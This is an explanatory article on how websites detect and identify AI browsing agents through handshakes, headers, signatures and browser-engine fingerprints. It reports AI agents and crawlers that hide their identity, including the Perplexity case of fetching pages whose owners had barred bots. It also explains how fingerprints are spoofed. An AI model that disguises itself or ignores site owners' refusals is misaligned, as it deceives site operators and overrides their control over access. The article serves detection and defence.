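# Identifying AI agent traffic by browser and runtime fingerprinting

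## What does a website see when an AI agent visits, and why is its declared name not enough?

Browser and runtime fingerprinting identifies software by the technical traits it shows when it visits a website. These traits include the encryption options it offers, the headers it sends, the way it draws graphics and the rhythm of its clicks. Advertisers and fraud investigators have long used them to tell people's devices apart. Site owners and security firms now apply the same methods to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on websites on someone's behalf.

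*FP-Agent*, a controlled study of seven agents, lists security, access control, traffic statistics and billing among the reasons a site would want to recognise AI agents (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). Most agent visits seem harmless. The security firm Cequence sampled 281,627 of them across five industries in mid-October 2026, and 85% only read pages or compared products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). About one in seven booked, bought, signed in or managed an account, and a mistake about identity on those visits can cost money.

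### The parts of an agent

An agent is made up of several parts, often from different makers. The model chooses the next action. The harness is the program that shows pages to the model and turns its choices into browser actions. Some harnesses give the model the page's underlying structure, some give it annotated screenshots, and some give it both. The model responds with a command, such as a click or a line of typing. As Wang and colleagues describe, the harness sends that command to an automation framework (a library such as Playwright that lets programs control a browser) or directly to the control channel built into Chrome. The browser runs on a host machine with its own operating system, graphics hardware and network address. A company or person, called the operator, runs the agent, usually on a task set by a user.

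A site receives data only from the browser and the machine running that browser, so anything it concludes about the model or the operator is an inference.

What a website sees depends largely on where the agent's browser runs. A cloud agent runs on the provider's servers, typically on many near-identical machines with data-centre addresses. A local agent runs on the user's own device, either as a browser extension (Anthropic's Claude for Chrome) or built into the browser (OpenAI's Atlas), and its requests go through the user's home connection. Wang and colleagues point out that a local agent's IP address and user-agent string (the text a client sends to identify its browser and operating system) therefore look the same as any human customer's.

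### One visit, layer by layer

Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's cloud agent, to visit a test page on his site and published the complete log in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*. The log is a useful example because its layers are inconsistent with each other.

A website first sees the visitor's IP address, which it can use to look up the country and the owner of the network, such as a home internet provider or a data centre. Willison's log showed an address in the United States. He guessed that the agent ran on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI's list of suppliers included several other possible hosts.

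Next, the client opens the encrypted handshake with a message listing the protocol versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. Different network code produces different lists, and JA4 is a short fingerprint that summarises the message. The message normally travels unencrypted, so equipment along the network path can read it too. But a site does not receive the message directly if it sits behind a relay that ends the visitor's encrypted connection. Willison's site sat behind Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for other websites, so Cloudflare received the handshake and his log does not record it.

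The website next receives the HTTP headers, which are lines of text that accompany each request. In this case, the user-agent string named Chrome 138 on macOS, while a second header listed the platform as Linux. An unmodified Chrome on a Mac would list macOS in both. Willison first thought the agent was being dishonest. Then he noticed a third header, Signature-Agent, which contained the address chatgpt.com.

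If the client loads the page in a real browser, the site's scripts can read JavaScript attributes such as time zone, screen size and installed plugins. Willison had put a line on the page that only a script could produce, and the agent reported it back to him, which means its browser ran the site's code. Many assistants instead fetch a page's text over HTTP without loading the page, which is why the firm Fingerprint built a detector that needs no script, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Fingerprint launches AI Assistant Detection* (2026). For those visitors, a site has only the address, the handshake and the headers.

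The last layer a website sees is the visitor's behaviour on the page. Scripts can record each keystroke, scroll, mouse movement and pause. Wang and colleagues derived 50 behavioural features from such records, alongside 418 browser features, and found the behavioural features more distinctive.

### How far an attribution reaches

Attribution means assigning traffic to a source, and an attribution claim is unclear without a stated level. Willison's visit supports claims at some levels much better than others.

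| Level | Question | What the logged visit supports |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Did a program make the visit? | Yes, given the signature headers |
| Software stack | Which browser, framework and system? | Chromium 138, apparently on Linux; framework unknown |
| Product | Which agent? | ChatGPT agent, once the signature checks out |
| Model | Which language model chose the actions? | Nothing |
| Operator | Who ran it, and for whom? | OpenAI as provider; nothing about the user |

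Evidence that identifies an agent at one level often doesn't identify it at the next. Two products may share a browser build, and one product may switch models without any change to its browser. Knowing the operator also may not identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can steer it. Thousands of unrelated users may therefore arrive under one identity, and a site that blocks the agent over one abusive customer blocks all the others too. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats sites' inability to see the user as a central problem of agent traffic. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports one response, a hashed user ID that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

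### Ways of declaring an identity

The simplest declaration is a name in the user-agent string. OpenAI documents four such names: GPTBot collects text for training models, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search, OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. Site owners can set crawling rules for each name in a text file called robots.txt, for example to refuse GPTBot but admit OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI warns that these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the visit. OpenAI also publishes a file of IP addresses for each name, so a site can check whether a request came from one of them. Google's *Changelog* records the same approach for its own agent, with a new name, Google-Agent, and matching IP address ranges added on 20 March 2026.

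A visitor's declared name and IP address are weak evidence of its identity. Anyone can copy a name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an honest agent may also prefer the plain Chromium string so that pages display properly. Addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them out, and a published list does little to tie an address to the service using it. Robots.txt is a request that a client can ignore. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* finds that bots follow it 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 sites, but a bot that calls itself Chrome matches no named group, so a count of compliance by name would miss it.

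Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote their draft to replace these methods with a signature scheme called Web Bot Auth.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory, by default at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. For each request the agent assembles a text to sign. The text must contain the destination (the site's domain or the full address) and the location of the keys, together with a creation time, an expiry time, the tag "web-bot-auth" and an identifier computed from the key itself.
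3. The agent signs the text with the private key and sends three headers. Signature holds the result, Signature-Input lists what it covers, and Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys.
4. The site, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection unless it already holds a current copy, and picks the key that matches the identifier.
5. The site rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature. The request is then verified, invalid or, if the site could not obtain the key, unverified.

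A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered text. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If a signature covers only the domain, anyone who observes one request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature in Willison's log also covered the method and path, and it expired after one hour. The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for each site's stored copy to expire.

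### Who signs in late 2026

The scheme is still a draft. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted it as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the timeline in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

According to OpenAI's undated help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company's cloud browser signs its outbound requests, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify the signatures automatically. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs only some Google-Agent requests and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. In October 2025, Amazon added signing as a preview to AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser it rents to agent developers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs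 with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI, AgentCore, the cloud-browser company Browserbase and the agent maker Manus joined a signed-agent programme run by Fingerprint, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity intelligence firm Fingerprint launches AI agent signature ecosystem for the web* (2026).

Meta's personal agent Muse browses and shops from cloud servers, and it sends most of the agent requests that one security firm observes (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). Muse did not identify itself at first. Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on some of its requests from about 12 October 2026, although Meta had not announced them. By the end of that month, relatively few requests were signed, and Segura concluded that sites still needed fingerprinting (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains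 a signed ID in a quiet test*).

### Agents that stay silent, and bots that borrow a name

When Amazon wanted to keep Meta's Muse out in September 2026, it had to rely on its conditions of use because Muse had no user-agent name that Amazon could disallow in robots.txt (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

A large telecom carrier had the same problem that month. One day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on the carrier's sites and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It was labeled as an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in, passed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills. It stood out after a browser update, when its share on the new version went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks to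 switch. Pogorelec attributes the jump to one operator updating a fleet of cloud browsers, which seems the best explanation. The link to the new agent is weaker because it rests mainly on the date. The carrier let the traffic continue and monitored it.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had registered new domains, barred all bots from them in robots.txt and then asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a client presenting itself as Chrome on macOS, from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it the traffic of other customers of Browserbase,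 a cloud browser service, through which it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page at a user's request is different from crawling. The experiment is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owners had refused bots. A generic Chrome string cannot confirm the daily volume, because requests from any customer of the same cloud browser service would look alike.

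The opposite failure is impersonation. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Attackers were trying stolen username and password pairs in bulk, a technique known as credential stuffing. For comparison, Cequence's sample of genuine agents from the same week contained only 281,627 visits. Attackers use a popular assistant's name because site owners hesitate to block it and lose its users, according to Fingerprint, as reported by SiliconANGLE. Cequence and Fingerprint both sell detection and benefit if the problem looks large, but the marketplace traffic is hard to explain innocently.

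Signatures help a site detect impersonation, but they hardly help it identify agents that give no name. If an agent signs every request, a site can reject unsigned requests that use its name. Google currently signs only some requests, so an unsigned request from "Google-Agent" may be genuine, and the site has to check the IP address instead. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest clients, and they warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evasive.

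### Measuring a detector

A site has to classify unsigned visitors by their observed traits, and any classifier that does this makes two kinds of error. Suppose a site receives 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people. If a detector flags 135 visits as agents and is right about 90, it has wrongly flagged 45 visits from people and missed 10 from agents.

- Precision is the share of flagged visits that were agents: 90/135, or about 0.67.
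- Recall is the share of agents that the detector caught: 90/100, or 0.90.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.77.
- The false positive rate is the share of human visits that the detector wrongly flagged: 45/900, or 5%.

The four numbers can differ widely. In this example, the false positive rate is only 5%, but a third of the flagged visitors are people. F1 does not count the 855 people whom the detector correctly left alone, so it cannot replace the false positive rate.

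Low recall is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the visits a detector missed until another method finds them. At one consumer brand, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, so the conventional scores had a recall of roughly 18% on it. When a classifier distinguishes among several agent products, each product has its own precision and recall. Researchers often report the average F1 across products, which can hide a product that the classifier regularly confuses with another.

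## How do network handshakes and request headers expose a false browser name?

A program can put any browser's name in its user-agent string, but its network code still opens connections in its own way. So a site can check the name against the TLS handshake, the start of the HTTP/2 connection and the other request headers.

### What the handshake contains

JA4 summarises the ClientHello, a handshake message in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The ClientHello lists cipher suites (sets of encryption algorithms) in order of preference. One of its extensions names the domain the client wants to reach. Another, called ALPN, lists the protocols the client can use once encryption starts, such as HTTP/2. Others list elliptic curves and signature algorithms.

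Application programmers usually leave this message to a TLS library, which fills in the lists according to the features its developers built. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested 12 automated tools in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They explain that Firefox uses a library called NSS, while Chromium-based browsers use BoringSSL. The fingerprints they recorded for Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 differed by one extension, probably because of an NSS update.

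Most custom programs inherit the fingerprint of their library, so a program written in Go will probably match other Go programs, according to APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023). The ClientHello is therefore better evidence of the library than of the program. Anderson and McGrew showed before AI agents existed that many applications can share one TLS fingerprint, according to *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). In Fayolle and colleagues' data, for example, the command-line tool curl and a Python client had the same fingerprint.

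### How Chrome broke JA3

Researchers at Salesforce introduced JA3 in 2017 to turn the ClientHello into a short code that security teams could share. Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, one of its creators, describes the method. JA3 takes the numeric codes for the TLS version, ciphers, extensions, elliptic curves and curve formats, and joins them in the order sent. One example, with eight of its 12 ciphers left out, is:

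`769,47-53-5-...-4,0-10-11,23-24-25,0`

Here 769 is the code for TLS 1.0. The ciphers come next, followed by three extensions, three curves and one curve format. The MD5 hash function then reduces the full string to 32 characters, in this case `ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5`. If a client swaps the order of two extensions, the hash changes completely.

This became a problem when Chrome stopped sending its extensions in a fixed order. The TLS standard allows any order, except that the pre_shared_key extension must come last. Google's BoringSSL library had offered shuffling as an option since June 2021 (Benjamin, 2021, *Add an option to permute ClientHello extension order*). In November 2022, Adrian announced that Chrome would use it (2022, *Intent to Ship*). He argued that server developers might come to depend on Chrome's fixed order, and that their servers could then fail when Chrome changed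 its TLS code.

Chrome's shuffling of its TLS extensions showed up in live traffic on 20 January 2023, when the share of Chrome clients with the usual JA3 began to fall sharply on Fastly's content delivery network. Foote, Kumar and Woodson, in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, calculated that Chrome could arrange its extensions in nearly 15 factorial ways, or about a trillion, so practically every new connection would have its own JA3. By the end of February, NSS had begun shuffling too, according to Catanzaro's *ClientHello extension permutation* (2023).

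The security company FoxIO released JA4 in September 2023. It sorts the ciphers and extensions before hashing them, so a shuffled Chrome handshake gives the same result each time. A JA4 code consists of a readable prefix, a hash of the sorted ciphers, and a hash of the sorted extensions together with the signature algorithms. An analyst can search for any part separately. APNIC describes a scanner that constantly changed its single cipher, producing a huge number of JA3 hashes. In JA4, only the cipher hash changed, and the other two parts were enough to track the scanner.

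Sorting the ciphers also discards their original order, which hints at the host's hardware. Chromium puts the AES ciphers first if the machine has hardware support for AES, and the ChaCha20 cipher first otherwise. Kang and colleagues therefore recorded the order separately.

### Reading two JA4 prefixes

The prefix t13d1516h2 is typical of Chrome. Kang and colleagues recorded t13d131100 in 0.2% of the connections from one agent whose other connections looked almost entirely like Chrome's.

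| Field | t13d1516h2 | t13d131100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | t: TLS over TCP | t: TLS over TCP |
| Highest TLS version | 13: TLS 1.3 | 13: TLS 1.3 |
| Destination | d: a domain name | d: a domain name |
| Cipher suites | 15 | 13 |
| Extensions | 16 | 11 |
| First protocol in ALPN | h2: HTTP/2 | 00: none |

The counts leave out GREASE, the meaningless values that Chrome adds to get servers to ignore entries they don't recognise.

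Suppose both clients name a current version of Chrome in their user-agent strings. The client with t13d131100 almost certainly didn't use Chrome's network code for that connection, since Chrome offers HTTP/2 through ALPN and this client offered no protocol. The scraping tools scrapy and wget also omit ALPN. The prefix doesn't identify the program that sent the message, which could be a helper program running beside a real browser.

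The client with the prefix t13d1516h2 has passed only a coarse check, because other software can have the same counts, and the hashes are more specific. Bocharov and Martinetti (2024), in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, decoded this prefix from the then-latest Chrome on Linux, and Fayolle and colleagues found it again in Chrome 144 in early 2026. The cipher hash was the same both times, but the extension hash had changed. A site therefore needs to compare the whole code with the values it expects for the browser version the client claims to be.

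One browser can also produce several correct handshake fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 20 handshakes from a person using Chrome 144. Nine used TCP and had the prefix t13d1516h2. The other 11 used QUIC, a newer transport protocol, and had prefixes that began with q and indicated only three ciphers. A rule that accepted only t13d1516h2 would have rejected the 11 QUIC handshakes. Chrome also adds the pre_shared_key extension when it resumes an earlier session, which raises the extension count by one.

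### How an HTTP/2 connection starts

Once encryption is in place, a client that uses HTTP/2 sends its preferences for the connection. Only the site, or a proxy that ends the encrypted connection for it, can read them. Researchers at Akamai showed in 2017 that these preferences can identify client software, and Kang and colleagues still use the Akamai format. It has four parts:

- SETTINGS values state limits such as the size of the header compression table, the number of simultaneous requests and the amount of data the server may send before it has to wait.
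- A window update raises the data limit for the connection as a whole.
- PRIORITY frames give requests a weight from 1 to 256. Recent versions of Chrome have mostly stopped sending them.
- Pseudo-headers carry the method, scheme, domain and path of each request. HTTP/2 requires them to come before the ordinary headers but doesn't fix their order, and different network code uses different orders.

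In HTTP/2 requests, Chrome sends the method first, then the domain, scheme and path. In 13% of one agent's connections, Kang and colleagues saw the domain first, then the method, path and scheme. They suspect that a separate HTTP client sent those requests directly. Checking HTTP/2 is useful because its code is often separate from the TLS code, so a client might match Chrome's TLS handshake and still send a Python library's SETTINGS values.

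### What the request headers add

JA4H, a companion to JA4, summarises the headers of a request. APNIC's example for Chrome begins ge20cr13enus, which stands for a GET request over HTTP/2 with a cookie, a referring page, 13 other headers and US English as the preferred language. The equivalent for a piece of malware is ge11cn020000, which stands for a GET request over HTTP/1.1 with a cookie, no referring page, two other headers and no language. Normal browsers rarely omit the Accept-Language header, so its absence suggests a bot. This is slightly weaker evidence than APNIC claims, because a privacy tool can remove the header from a person's request.

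Header order can also be distinctive, but it is easy to measure badly. Kang and colleagues found a different order in almost every page request from all six agents they tested (for example, 209 orders in 210 requests). They suggest that agents rearrange headers to suit the task. This seems unlikely, because the browser's network code normally assembles the headers without input from the model. The variation may well come from their logger, which is a Go program. According to the documentation for *JA4Plus*, a fingerprinting library for Go, Go programs can't easily observe headers in the order the client sent them.

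Client hints repeat much of the user-agent string in separate headers. By default, Chromium-based browsers send the browser's brand and major version, its platform and whether the device is mobile. Firefox and Safari don't send them. A request that names Firefox but includes client hints is suspicious, and so is an HTTPS request that names a current Chrome but lacks them. The values can also conflict. In Willison's log, for example, one header had macOS and another had Linux. Kang and colleagues found that the user-agent string and the client hints disagreed in 93% of the requests from one agent framework. The hints named HeadlessChrome, which is Chrome running without a visible window, while the user-agent string usually named Edge. Chrome also includes a made-up brand such as "Not;A=Brand" to stop sites relying on a fixed list, so a strange brand name is not evidence of forgery.

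Browsers use another group of headers, Sec-Fetch, to describe why they are making a request:

- Sec-Fetch-Mode gives the type of request, such as "navigate" for opening a page.
- Sec-Fetch-Dest gives the use of the result, such as "document", "image" or "script".
- Sec-Fetch-Site gives the relationship between the site that started the request and its destination. The value is "none" when, for example, a person types an address.
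- Sec-Fetch-User has the value "?1" when a user's action started the navigation.

The values of a request's Sec-Fetch headers have to make sense together. When a person types an address, Chrome sends `Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate`, `Sec-Fetch-Dest: document`, `Sec-Fetch-Site: none` and `Sec-Fetch-User: ?1`. A request for an image embedded in a page should not have `Sec-Fetch-Site: none`, because the page caused the request. All the major browsers now send Sec-Fetch headers over HTTPS, so a client that identifies itself as a current browser but omits them is also suspect.

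Kang and colleagues turned such rules into an automatic test, but two of their rules are too strict. One flags any navigation without Sec-Fetch-User, although browsers omit that header when a script, rather than a user's action, opens a page. The other flags cross-origin (CORS) requests whose destination isn't empty, although browsers normally send such requests for fonts and JavaScript modules. The test flagged 89% of one agent's requests, some of which may have been normal.

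### How well handshake detection works

These checks work best on simple bots that falsely identify themselves as browsers. *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (Li et al., 2021) found large-scale activity by bots that named ordinary browsers in their user-agent strings but used basic HTTP libraries to make their handshakes.

Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, report much broader success. They trained classifiers on about 50,000 records labelled as bad bots and 149,000 as benign from JA4DB, a community fingerprint database. Their better model reached an F1 score of 0.9734. It missed 201 of the 10,043 bots in the test set and wrongly flagged 336 of the 29,037 benign records, a false positive rate of about 1.2%.

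The labels make this result hard to trust. After removing well-known crawlers such as Googlebot, Jarad and Bıçakcı labelled a record as a bad bot if its application field contained the word "bot", and as benign if it did not. A scraper recorded under a browser's name would have counted as benign. They also list the application field among the model's inputs, which would give the model the answer. But when they describe the most influential inputs, they put the cipher hash first and don't mention the application field, so the leak may have mattered less than the input list implies. Even so, the test measured how well JA4 recognises software already identified as a bot in the database, which is much easier than finding a disguised one.

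Fayolle and colleagues tested a classifier on a harder task. They left out the simple scrapers, and the classifier had to distinguish between people, automation frameworks and agents, and between one agent and another. With JA4 alone, its F1 score was 0.415. Part of the gap comes from having many classes instead of two, but much of it is because many of the tools drove real browsers.

### Where the evidence runs out

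An agent that drives real Chrome sends Chrome's handshake. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, several local agents had the same JA4 code as a person's Chrome 144, and stealth modes made little difference because they didn't change the TLS code. Jarad and Bıçakcı acknowledge this limit and rate JA4's protection against such automation as low or none. A handshake that doesn't fit the named browser is therefore strong evidence of other software, but a match gives almost no information about whether a person is present.

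Software can also copy a browser's handshake. In 2019, Frolov and Wustrow studied TLS fingerprints in a very large amount of real traffic and released a library that can reproduce any ClientHello. Jarad and Bıçakcı describe JA4 fingerprints as hard to fake, but Bocharov and Martinetti, who work on bot detection at Cloudflare, say that clients can spoof fingerprints easily. Bocharov and Martinetti's view is more convincing for the handshake alone, since anyone can record a genuine one and existing libraries can copy it. It takes more work to also match the same browser version's HTTP/2 preferences and headers, and an imitator has to repeat that work as the browser changes.

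A proxy that only passes encrypted data along leaves the handshake intact, so changing IP address through one doesn't change the JA4. A proxy that decrypts the traffic opens its own connection to the site, so the site receives the proxy's handshake instead of the client's. In Fayolle and colleagues' logs, the tools curl and wget normally had different JA4 codes, but each produced the same third code once, probably because Cloudflare's relay had made the connection. Some company firewalls and antivirus programs also decrypt traffic, so an employee using ordinary Chrome can appear to have a false browser name.

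Genuine updates cause false alarms too. Bocharov and Martinetti report that some Cloudflare customers blocked an unfamiliar JA3, then found that it came from a new browser release or from phones with an updated operating system. In 2024, Cloudflare was analysing more than 15 million different JA4 codes a day, too many for a site to check by hand. Cloudflare now gives customers statistics on each code, such as the share of its requests that include a browser's name. That share was 94.2% for the Chrome code in Cloudflare's example, so about one request in 17 had Chrome's handshake but no browser name.

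## Which differences between browser engines survive a changed user-agent string?

A browser engine is the code that runs a page's scripts and draws the page. Chrome uses V8 for scripts and Blink for drawing, Firefox uses SpiderMonkey and Gecko, and Safari uses JavaScriptCore and WebKit. Changing the user-agent string doesn't change this code, so Chrome with a Firefox user-agent string still has Chrome's functions, bugs and way of drawing letters.

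A site can therefore run a script whose result depends on the engine, and compare that result with what the browser named in the user-agent string would return. This works only on visitors that run scripts. A relay that decrypts traffic changes the handshake but not the script's result, because the script runs in the visitor's browser.

### Properties, error messages and arithmetic

Web standards leave many details open, and browser makers add features at different times. *JavaScript Template Attacks* (Schwarz, Lackner and Gruss, 2019) automated the search for the resulting differences.

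1. A script starts at `window`, the object through which a page reaches nearly everything else, and follows its links to other objects, noting every property it finds.
2. It reads each property's value three or four times and discards values that change, such as page-loading times.
3. The researchers repeat this in other browsers and on other machines, and keep the properties that differ or exist in only some of them.

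Researchers tested 40 combinations of browser and machine, using Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Tor Browser on three PCs, three virtual machines and three phones. On the same machine, Chrome 67 and Firefox 61 differed in 14,544 properties. About 60% of these differences were in the text a browser returns when a script asks for a function's source code. For the built-in function `eval`, Chrome returns 33 characters on one line, while Firefox adds line breaks and indentation and returns 37. Excluding that text left 5,796 differences.

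The method distinguished all 40 combinations without error. The researchers had already recorded every combination, so this result shows that differences are plentiful, but not that a site could identify a setup it had never seen. Any two Chrome releases from 60 to 67 also differed in at least one property, as did any two Firefox releases from 53 to 60.

Property order is another clue to the engine. JavaScript generally lists an object's named properties in the order they were created, and engines don't all create their built-in properties in the same order, so two browsers with identical features can return different lists.

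JavaScript error messages differ between engines because the language standard specifies an error's type but not its wording. If a script reads `user.name` when `user` is undefined, Chrome reports "Cannot read properties of undefined (reading 'name')", while Safari reports "undefined is not an object (evaluating 'user.name')". Changing the user-agent string doesn't affect either message.

The JavaScript standard also lets engines approximate functions such as sine, so the last digits of a result may depend on the engine's mathematical library. *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) found that Fingerprint's commercial service still collects such results. Firefox has standardised some of them to make its users harder to tell apart, which leaves sites fewer differences to measure.

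### Tests that an engine fails

An engine can be identified by its mistakes as well as by its features. Mulazzani, Reschl and colleagues used test262, the official test suite for the JavaScript standard, in *Fast and Reliable Browser Identification with JavaScript Engine Fingerprinting* (2013). The version they ran on desktop browsers had 11,148 tests and took about ten minutes. They noticed that Firefox and Safari failed completely different tests.

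A site needs only a few of the tests. Mulazzani and colleagues looked for tests that exactly one browser on their list failed. Four such tests, one per browser, were enough to distinguish Opera 11.64, Firefox 12, Internet Explorer 9 and Chrome 20. A decision tree needed only two tests per visitor. Opera and Firefox failed the first test and the other two passed it, and a second test then distinguished the two browsers that remained.

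A trial of the method covered 189 visits by colleagues, students and friends. The script ran 40 tests, ten for each of four browser versions, in about 90 milliseconds on a PC. It correctly identified all 175 visits from browsers on its list, judged against the user-agent string and the browser each visitor chose from a menu. In 15 cases, the visitor chose the wrong browser and the script was right. The other 14 visits came from browsers not on the list. This is a weakness of the method, because an unlisted browser with a similar engine could pass for a listed one.

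Tor Browser, a modified Firefox, for a time named an old Firefox version in its user-agent string so that its users would look alike. One release named Firefox 5, which fails 264 tests, but it failed only 165, the same number as Firefox 12. Of nine releases tested, six named the wrong version, and the test results exposed all six.

These specific tests are now obsolete. Chrome 8 failed 1,022 tests and Chrome 21 failed nine, so the mistakes were already disappearing when the study appeared. The principle still applies because the standard keeps growing and engines adopt its new parts at different times. But a site would have to keep choosing new tests, and as engines fix old bugs, most of those tests would check for recent features.

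### Counting properties at a financial company

*Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that needs less time and data, built for a large financial company to detect anti-detect browsers. These browsers let users forge browser attributes, and criminals load stolen profiles into them to take over accounts. The company allowed the check at most 100 milliseconds and one kilobyte per visitor.

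The script counts properties instead of recording thousands of them. JavaScript objects inherit properties from templates called prototypes, and the number of properties on a prototype changes as browsers gain or lose features. Kalantari and colleagues counted the properties of 1,006 prototypes across many browser versions and kept the 200 whose counts varied most. They added 313 checks from earlier research for particular properties, then removed the counts and checks that were constant or unreliable in real traffic. This left 22 counts and six checks, which took six milliseconds to collect.

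A clustering algorithm sorted about 205,000 sessions into 11 groups by these 28 values, without using the user-agent strings. Each browser version was then assigned to the group containing most of the sessions with that version in their user-agent strings. If a new session has a Firefox 110 user-agent string but its values fall in a Chrome group, the system flags it. The risk score is 20 if the group contains no version of the browser in the user-agent string. Otherwise, it is the difference between the version number in the string and that browser's nearest version in the group, divided by four and rounded down.

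Kalantari and colleagues report a clustering accuracy of 99.6%, meaning that sessions naming the same browser version nearly always fell in the same group. This figure does not measure how many forgeries the system caught.

Over four and a half months, the system flagged 897 of the 205,000 sessions. About 2% of the flagged sessions were involved in an account takeover within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions, so flagged sessions were nearly five times as likely to be involved in one. But 2% of 897 is about 18 sessions, and 0.43% of 205,000 is about 880, so the system flagged only around one takeover session in 50. The flag works better as one input to a risk score than as a reason to block someone.

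Recall is low partly because a forger can use an engine that matches the claimed browser. Kalantari and colleagues examined 11 releases of anti-detect browsers. Two had values that matched no genuine browser, and seven kept the values of one genuine browser whatever browser name the user chose. The researchers' system targets both kinds. The other two, both versions of AdsPower, switched to a matching engine when the user changed the name. A criminal can also use an ordinary browser and forge only its surroundings, so that the name and engine still match.

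Honest visitors can also fail the check. Turning off service workers in Firefox sets some counts to zero, and the DuckDuckGo extension adds two properties to one prototype in Chrome. The Brave browser sent the same user-agent string as Chrome 111 but had different counts. Kalantari and colleagues dropped the most affected values, which reduced such errors but also discarded some evidence. They found that the system needed retraining after about three months because new browser versions no longer fitted the old groups.

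### Three checks on a false Firefox

Suppose a visitor's user-agent string names Firefox 110, but the software is really Chrome 112. The site runs three of the checks described above.

| Check | Genuine Firefox 110 | This visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Property counts | Group for Firefox 101–114 | Group for Chrome and Edge 110–113 |
| Text returned for `eval` | 37 characters | 33 characters |
| Error on reading `user.name` when `user` has no value | "can't access property "name", user is undefined" | "Cannot read properties of undefined (reading 'name')" |

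A Chromium engine explains all three results, and no common Firefox setting does, although an extension could have changed the property counts and a forger could make `eval` return 37 characters. The property counts also suggest a version between 110 and 113. The other two checks don't narrow down the version much because Chrome has returned the same texts through many releases.

From this table, the site's operator can tell that the browser name is false and roughly which engine is running, but not whether the visitor is an agent. A person who installed an extension to change the user-agent string would produce the same results.

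A false version is harder to detect than a false engine. If the same visitor had claimed to be Chrome 100, the `eval` text and the error message would both have been correct. Only the property counts would have been wrong for that version, and the risk score would have been just 2, which is the ten-version gap between 100 and 110 divided by four and rounded down.

### Drawing and sound

A script can have the browser draw text and shapes on a hidden area of the page, called a canvas, and then read back the pixels. Engines draw curves and smooth their edges slightly differently. The pixels also depend on the operating system's fonts and the graphics hardware, so they can show that a browser is running on a different kind of machine from the one given in its user-agent string, even when the engine matches.

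*Picasso* (Bursztein, Malyshev and colleagues, 2016) uses canvas drawing as a challenge that a visitor can't easily answer with a stored result. Google's server sends a random number, which the visitor's browser uses to choose a sequence of curves, text, colours and shadows. After each shape, the script hashes the canvas together with the previous hash, so one wrong pixel changes the final answer. The server can't calculate the correct answer without the visitor's hardware, so it compares the visitor's answer with those from many earlier visitors with the same kind of device.

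Text was the most useful shape to draw. In a trial with about 272,000 responses from 2013, text always separated Windows from macOS, while the other shapes did so at most 20.5% of the time. Every shape separated Chrome from Firefox.

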